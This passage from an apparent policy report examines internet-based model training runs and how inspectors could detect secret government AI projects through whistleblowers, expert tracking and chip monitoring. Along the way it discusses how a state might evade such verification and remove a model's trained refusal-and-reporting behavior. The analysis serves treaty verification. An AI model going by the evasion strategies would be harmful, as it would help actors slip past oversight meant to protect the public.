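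Epoch AI doubts that small groups could gather enough computers to keep up that pace. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network is a more optimistic comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their size in 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows whether people would lend AI chips as readily as they mine Bitcoin.

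The 2026 runs suggest that growth has already slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had described in a report 15 months earlier. That is a factor of about 5 per year, the same as at the frontier, so at that rate the gap would not be closing. Growth by a factor of 20 per year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026. Pluralis-8B, which finished three months after Covenant-72B, used about a fifteenth as much compute. A growth rate based on two runs is very uncertain, and one large project could restore the old trend.

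Epoch AI may also have overestimated how powerful the networks were. It put the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest AI data centers. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, at which training would take about 80 days. That would make the largest data centers about 4,000 times as fast as the network, rather than 300.

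So Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training won't catch up this decade looks likely to hold, even though its estimate of past growth now looks too high to use for predicting future growth. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a much larger run, but this comes from a cryptocurrency company's blog, and a plan is weak evidence that the run will succeed.

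Prime Intellect, one of the pioneers of training over the internet, has recently focused on other work. After INTELLECT-2 it trained INTELLECT-3, again starting from an existing model but this time on a central cluster. In August 2026 it launched a coding agent, which users had downloaded more than 300,000 times by October. Thomas and colleagues describe the company's infrastructure as a base for large groups of agents, automated research and reinforcement learning. They don't say that Prime Intellect has given up pre-training over the internet, but the company seems to see better opportunities in building on other developers' models.

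### The few who design and the many who lend

The number of participants in these runs is a poor measure of how many people know how to train a model, because lending a computer takes almost no knowledge of training. In the Pluralis run, software checked each new computer's hardware and connection, assigned it to the stage that most needed help, and updated its copy of the parameters before it could influence the model. A computer that failed two of its last three attempts to exchange data removed itself from the run.

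Covenant's system doesn't depend on participants being honest. A program called a validator tests some of the contributions by checking whether they improve the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also checks whether a contribution helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on random text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and their score goes down. Rewards for useful contributions give people a reason to join, and they don't need to understand how the model works to take part.

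The designers are a much smaller group. The report on Covenant-72B has nine authors, and the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B have 12 each. These author lists, like DeepSeek's, may leave out some contributors. Even at twice the size, each team would be far smaller than the 150 researchers and engineers credited on DeepSeek-V3.

The lenders also supplied less computing power than you would expect from their number. Only about 60 could take part in the Pluralis run at once, and Pluralis added 44 computers of its own. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the total computing power. If its computers in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. It also let only its own machines do the averaging, because a lender who left halfway through a round could spoil it for everyone else.

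The whole pool was small by industry standards. Avraham and colleagues estimate that it was 63 percent as efficient as an ordinary H100 cluster, so about 25 H100s in one room could have done the job in the same 40 days. Pluralis says it limited the run to small, scattered machines to test the system under the hardest conditions. An earlier public Pluralis run, of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, involved more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.

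### What the runs show about know-how

Training over the internet takes more engineering skill than training in a data center, because its designers must handle slow connections and unreliable machines on top of the usual problems. Several teams of about ten people at different organizations have now done it, using different methods. This is good evidence that organizations other than a few large companies can pre-train a model with tens of billions of parameters.

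The teams had to learn much of this by experiment. Cruz's team first opened its system to the public in June 2025, planning to train a model with 15 billion parameters. The system collapsed almost immediately under heavy load and deliberate attacks. The team went back to a model a tenth as large and ran more than 700 experiments on it over the next nine months. By Cruz's account, these covered almost 15 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 200 times as much compute as was used for Orion-100B itself.

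The other groups also needed people who could recognize and fix problems during a run. Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, a progress report on Covenant's run, describes a validator that became unstable because of the model's size, which could leave participants out of step. Later, when fewer people than expected were taking part, the engineers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow more time. When progress stalled near the end, they reduced the size of the combined updates by about a third, which helped.

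Some problems were specific to training over the internet. Pluralis found that the forward and backward passes must use the same computer at each stage, because the copies of a stage differ slightly between averaging rounds. In a test on a smaller model, sending the backward pass to a different copy made the loss visibly worse within about a thousand steps. A team that had trained only on ordinary clusters would have had no reason to learn this.

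These groups also relied heavily on others' published work. Covenant's model follows the design of Meta's Llama 3 and uses a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) from Google's Gemma 3, and Pluralis trained on a public collection of filtered web pages. Google DeepMind and Meta have also researched internet training extensively, though Epoch AI expects leading companies to keep using data centers, which are more efficient. The small groups could concentrate on communication because most of the other choices had already been made for them.

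It is unclear whether these teams could train a near-frontier model if they had the chips. Their models are simpler than DeepSeek-V3. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both use all their parameters for every token, which avoids the heavy traffic that comes with mixture-of-experts models. Covenant's post-training was a short round of imitation on about 15 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning. A lack of computing power explains some of this simplicity, and it has also prevented anyone from testing these teams on anything larger.

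The planned trillion-parameter run could show how much depends on the original engineers. BlockEden.xyz describes it as a bet, made after a dispute over how the network should be run, that the network's reward system matters more than the people who built it. If the network can train a much larger model without those people, others must have learned how from the published code and reports. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might not have attracted enough computers.

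## The trail of people a secret project would leave

A government training a model in secret could not invite strangers to lend it computers, but its research team might be no larger than the teams that organize training over the internet. Each member would know something about the project, as would the people who bought its chips, ran its data center and approved its budget. These people and the traces they leave are the project's human trail.

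Inspectors can look for a secret project by encouraging people inside it to talk, which works best if the project employs many people. They can also watch the people able to staff one, which is easiest when there are few of them in the world.

### The tools

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, and 12 are for monitoring organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, as OpenAI or DeepSeek might. Five would check what known chips are being used for, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the tools for finding covert projects, though the ranking is an informal judgment of costs and benefits.

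A whistleblower program needs a safe way to report. A state can film its engineers or tamper with their computers, so encrypted messages aren't enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require the state to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the state could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also use the visit to compare the state's declarations with what they know from their own work, so an engineer who has never heard of a secret project might still notice a false declaration.

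Rewards may help too. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than money to an engineer in a country that imprisons people for leaks.

Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, for example when their stories contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not established that they are reliable, though the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their staff.

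Auditors would work full-time inside known AI labs, much as federal inspectors have at every U.S. nuclear power plant since 1978. They couldn't see an undeclared project, but they might notice if a lab's best engineers stopped coming to work. Intelligence agencies could search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Police could run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a covert project and sees who accepts.

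*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Only two, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would monitor researchers' employment. Five include protections for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence.

| Tool | Works best if |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | The project employs many people |
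| Interviews with the project's staff | The project employs many people |
| Spies and informants | The project employs many people |
| Tracking where experts work | Few people in the world could staff the project |
| Interviews with known experts | Few people in the world could staff the project |
| Sting operations | Few people in the world could staff the project |
| Auditors in known labs | Few organizations could supply the staff |

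### How likely someone is to talk

To see how a project's size affects its risk of disclosure, suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it at some point, regardless of what the others do. The 1 percent is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − 0.99^(number of members)

The table applies this to four team sizes: Marin's ten full-time staff, DeepSeek's Key Team of 31, the 150 researchers and engineers credited on V3, and the 356 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. The last column uses a chance of 0.1 percent instead.

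| People | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 31 | 27% | 3% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 356 | 97% | 30% |

If the 1 percent figure is about right, a project with hundreds of people would be hard to keep secret, but one with 31 would probably stay hidden. If the true figure is ten times lower, even the largest group would more likely than not keep the secret.

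The calculation makes secret projects look easier to catch than they are, because it wrongly assumes that team members decide independently whether to talk. They have the same employer, face the same threats and have passed the same loyalty checks, so in some projects almost anyone might talk and in others nobody would. Suppose half of all projects are so tightly controlled that nobody ever talks, while in the other half each member has a 2 percent chance of talking. The average chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that a 150-person project leaks falls from 78 to 48 percent.

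A state can also make each member less likely to expose the project by choosing people it trusts, watching them closely, and telling most of them only about their own part of the work. An engineer who cleans data or repairs servers may not know that the model is illegal. But a treaty that made the work a crime and rewarded people for reporting it would give members more reason to talk.

### What happens to people who speak up

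Whistleblowing in other industries offers a little evidence. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

Between 57 and 67 percent of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. At least 13 percent received death threats. Only 13 percent tried to stay anonymous, but the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, because anonymous ones are less likely to become famous.

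These cases can't show how often insiders speak, because the sample contains only people who did. Each whistleblower may have had anywhere from zero to a hundred colleagues who knew and said nothing. The organizations were also much larger than any small lab, with a median of about 38,000 employees. About three quarters of the cases took place in the United States, where whistleblowers have more legal protection than they would in many countries that might run a secret project.

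The NSA appears three times in the sample, so even an agency that vets its staff and gives them lie-detector tests can't always keep a secret. But it has far more employees than a secret AI project would need.

Whistleblowers may also report too late. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it, but half of all first reports went to someone inside the organization. DeepSeek's V3 training run took less than two months. If engineers learned that a project was illegal only when its main run began, the model could be finished before anyone outside heard about it. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a project during the preparations, which took DeepSeek about two years from its first hires.

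A reporting office also has to pick out the useful tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite one account that only 30 to 50 employees sort through all the tips. An AI office would cover fewer companies, but it would probably still receive many reports from people who had mistaken permitted work for prohibited work.

### Watching the people who could do the work

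Tracking experts depends on how many people could staff a project. For another illustration, suppose inspectors watch 1,000 qualified people chosen at random, and a secret project also picks its staff at random from everyone who is qualified:

chance that the project includes nobody under watch ≈ (1 − 1,000 / pool)^(number of members)

| Qualified people in the world | 10-person project | 31-person project | 150-person project |
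|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 50,000 | 82% | 53% | 5% |
| 500,000 | 98% | 94% | 74% |

If the pool of people with the talent is 5,000, about the size of the technical staff at the top AI companies, watching 1,000 of them would almost certainly cover someone in a 31-person project. Watching 1,000 would be nearly useless if the pool is 500,000, which is roughly the upper end of Altman's guess. The published estimates differ too much for anyone to say how well a watch list would work.

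Neither side would choose at random. Inspectors would start with the most experienced people, which could make their list much more effective than the table suggests. If they watched 100 of the roughly 150 people Luan considers able to lead a project, and a project needed five of the 150, the chance of missing all five would be 0.4 percent.

The state could, however, avoid anyone it believed was being watched. This would be easy for a country with many engineers, because it would know which of them foreigners had interviewed or tried to contact. Assuming that the state recruits at random therefore probably overstates how well a watch list would work against a country like China or the United States. It understates how well the list would work against a country with few engineers, which would have to recruit from the same small group that inspectors were watching.

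Even if inspectors are watching someone in the project, they might not discover it. They might see only that an engineer has published less this year. If they watched 1,000 people, many would change jobs or publish less for ordinary reasons, and each case would take time to check.

### People outside the research team

Many people besides the researchers would know that something was going on. For a hidden data center, Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance and security staff, the people who design and set up the cluster, suppliers of chips and power, and staff in finance, procurement and legal departments. Officials who ordered or discussed the project would also know about it. If a project involved 31 researchers and 100 of these other people, and each person had a 1 percent chance of talking, the chance of a disclosure would be 73 percent, compared with 27 percent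 for the researchers alone.

That is probably too optimistic, because an electrician may know only that a building uses a lot of power. Still, a report of an undeclared building full of AI chips would be enough to justify an inspection, even if it came from someone who knew nothing about the model.

Hiding a data center better tends to involve more people. An underwater data center, for example, would be hard to see from a satellite, but few companies have experience building one, and their employees could report the project.

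A state can avoid most of these witnesses by using an existing data center. The construction workers and suppliers would have nothing unusual to report. That would leave the researchers, a few officials, the people who manage the cluster, and anyone who falsified its records. Marin's training run on donated chips suggests that this group could be small.

Buying chips leaves the best-documented trail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. Although the participants tried to hide the trade, there is a lot of evidence of it, much of which presumably came from people who talked or kept records.

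But Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, so more than half of the smuggled computing power probably left no public trace. The untraced part would be enough for about 175 clusters as powerful as the one that trained V3. Most of it probably went to ordinary companies, but a secret project could have bought a small share without attracting attention. Investigators also had years to collect this evidence, whereas enforcing a treaty might require such evidence within weeks.

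### If AI systems do the research

All these calculations assume that people do most of the work. The number of people a project needs could fall quickly, because AI systems are taking over parts of AI research, including some of the judgment that made experienced people valuable.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. The eight research tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

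Claude Opus 5.5 used the chip 2.3 times as efficiently as the best humans, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration came from models finding good solutions faster.

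These tasks are easier to automate than a whole project. They gave quick feedback, and they ran on one chip, which can't produce the faults that appear when thousands of chips work together. The researchers also supplied the problem, whereas a lab has to decide which problems are worth solving. But a secret project copying known methods would not need to choose many new problems, so this limit would matter less to it than to a lab at the frontier.

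AI companies are also automating more of their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

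These figures don't clearly show how much smaller a team could be, because companies can use the time they save to do more research instead of employing fewer people. If a 150-person project could cut its staff by 26 percent, the chance of a disclosure would fall only from 78 to 67 percent, assuming the same 1 percent chance for each member. A 90 percent cut would lower it to 14 percent. Automation at the level of August 2026 therefore probably wouldn't ruin people-based verification, but almost complete automation would.

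Automation could also make tracking experts less effective by letting less experienced people do the work. A state might be able to staff a project with ordinary software engineers who ask an AI model what to do when the training loss spikes. Inspectors would then have to monitor more people, even though the team they were looking for would be smaller.

A secret project would still need officials to approve it, workers to maintain the data center, and, if the government were cautious, people to supervise the AI systems. But it would need fewer people, and the state could choose them for loyalty instead of rare technical skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if companies need radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks. In a secret project, needing fewer researchers would also remove many of the people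 who might object.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report any they notice. A state could remove this behavior from a model it had downloaded, but it would need people to do the work, and they would know its purpose.

### People or chips

The case for relying on chips gets stronger as research needs fewer people. Scher writes that once AI systems are good enough at research, "only compute is needed". Harack and colleagues think that with a serious effort, governments could reliably check compliance with rules for data centers within a few years.

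New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip and track it to a monitored data center. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a project could spread its training over many small sites.

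Chips that already exist are the main weakness of this approach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. By the same ratio, the cluster that trained V3 would have used about 2 megawatts, so satellites might well miss one like it.

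As better methods reduce the computing power a secret project needs, its chips become harder to find. Its staff do too, because a smaller data center employs fewer people, so searching for people makes up less for the difficulty of finding chips. A project with 500 chips and 15 people could escape both kinds of search.

The two approaches still help each other. People have to buy the smuggled chips and write the false records. According to an industry expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, each change to a chip's design needs several approvals, so many people at the manufacturer would normally find out if a state tried to secretly change the design to defeat the monitoring.

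Expert tracking may work better for people who could defeat chip monitoring than for people who train models. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. It would be much easier to stay in contact with a few hundred people than with the 50,000 or more who might be able to join a training project. Both figures are rough guesses, and intelligence agencies presumably employ others whom academics don't know about.

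Tools that rely on people need little preparation, so a treaty signed soon would have to depend heavily on them at first, along with simple measures such as visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. The longer governments waited, the less they could expect from interviews and whistleblowers.
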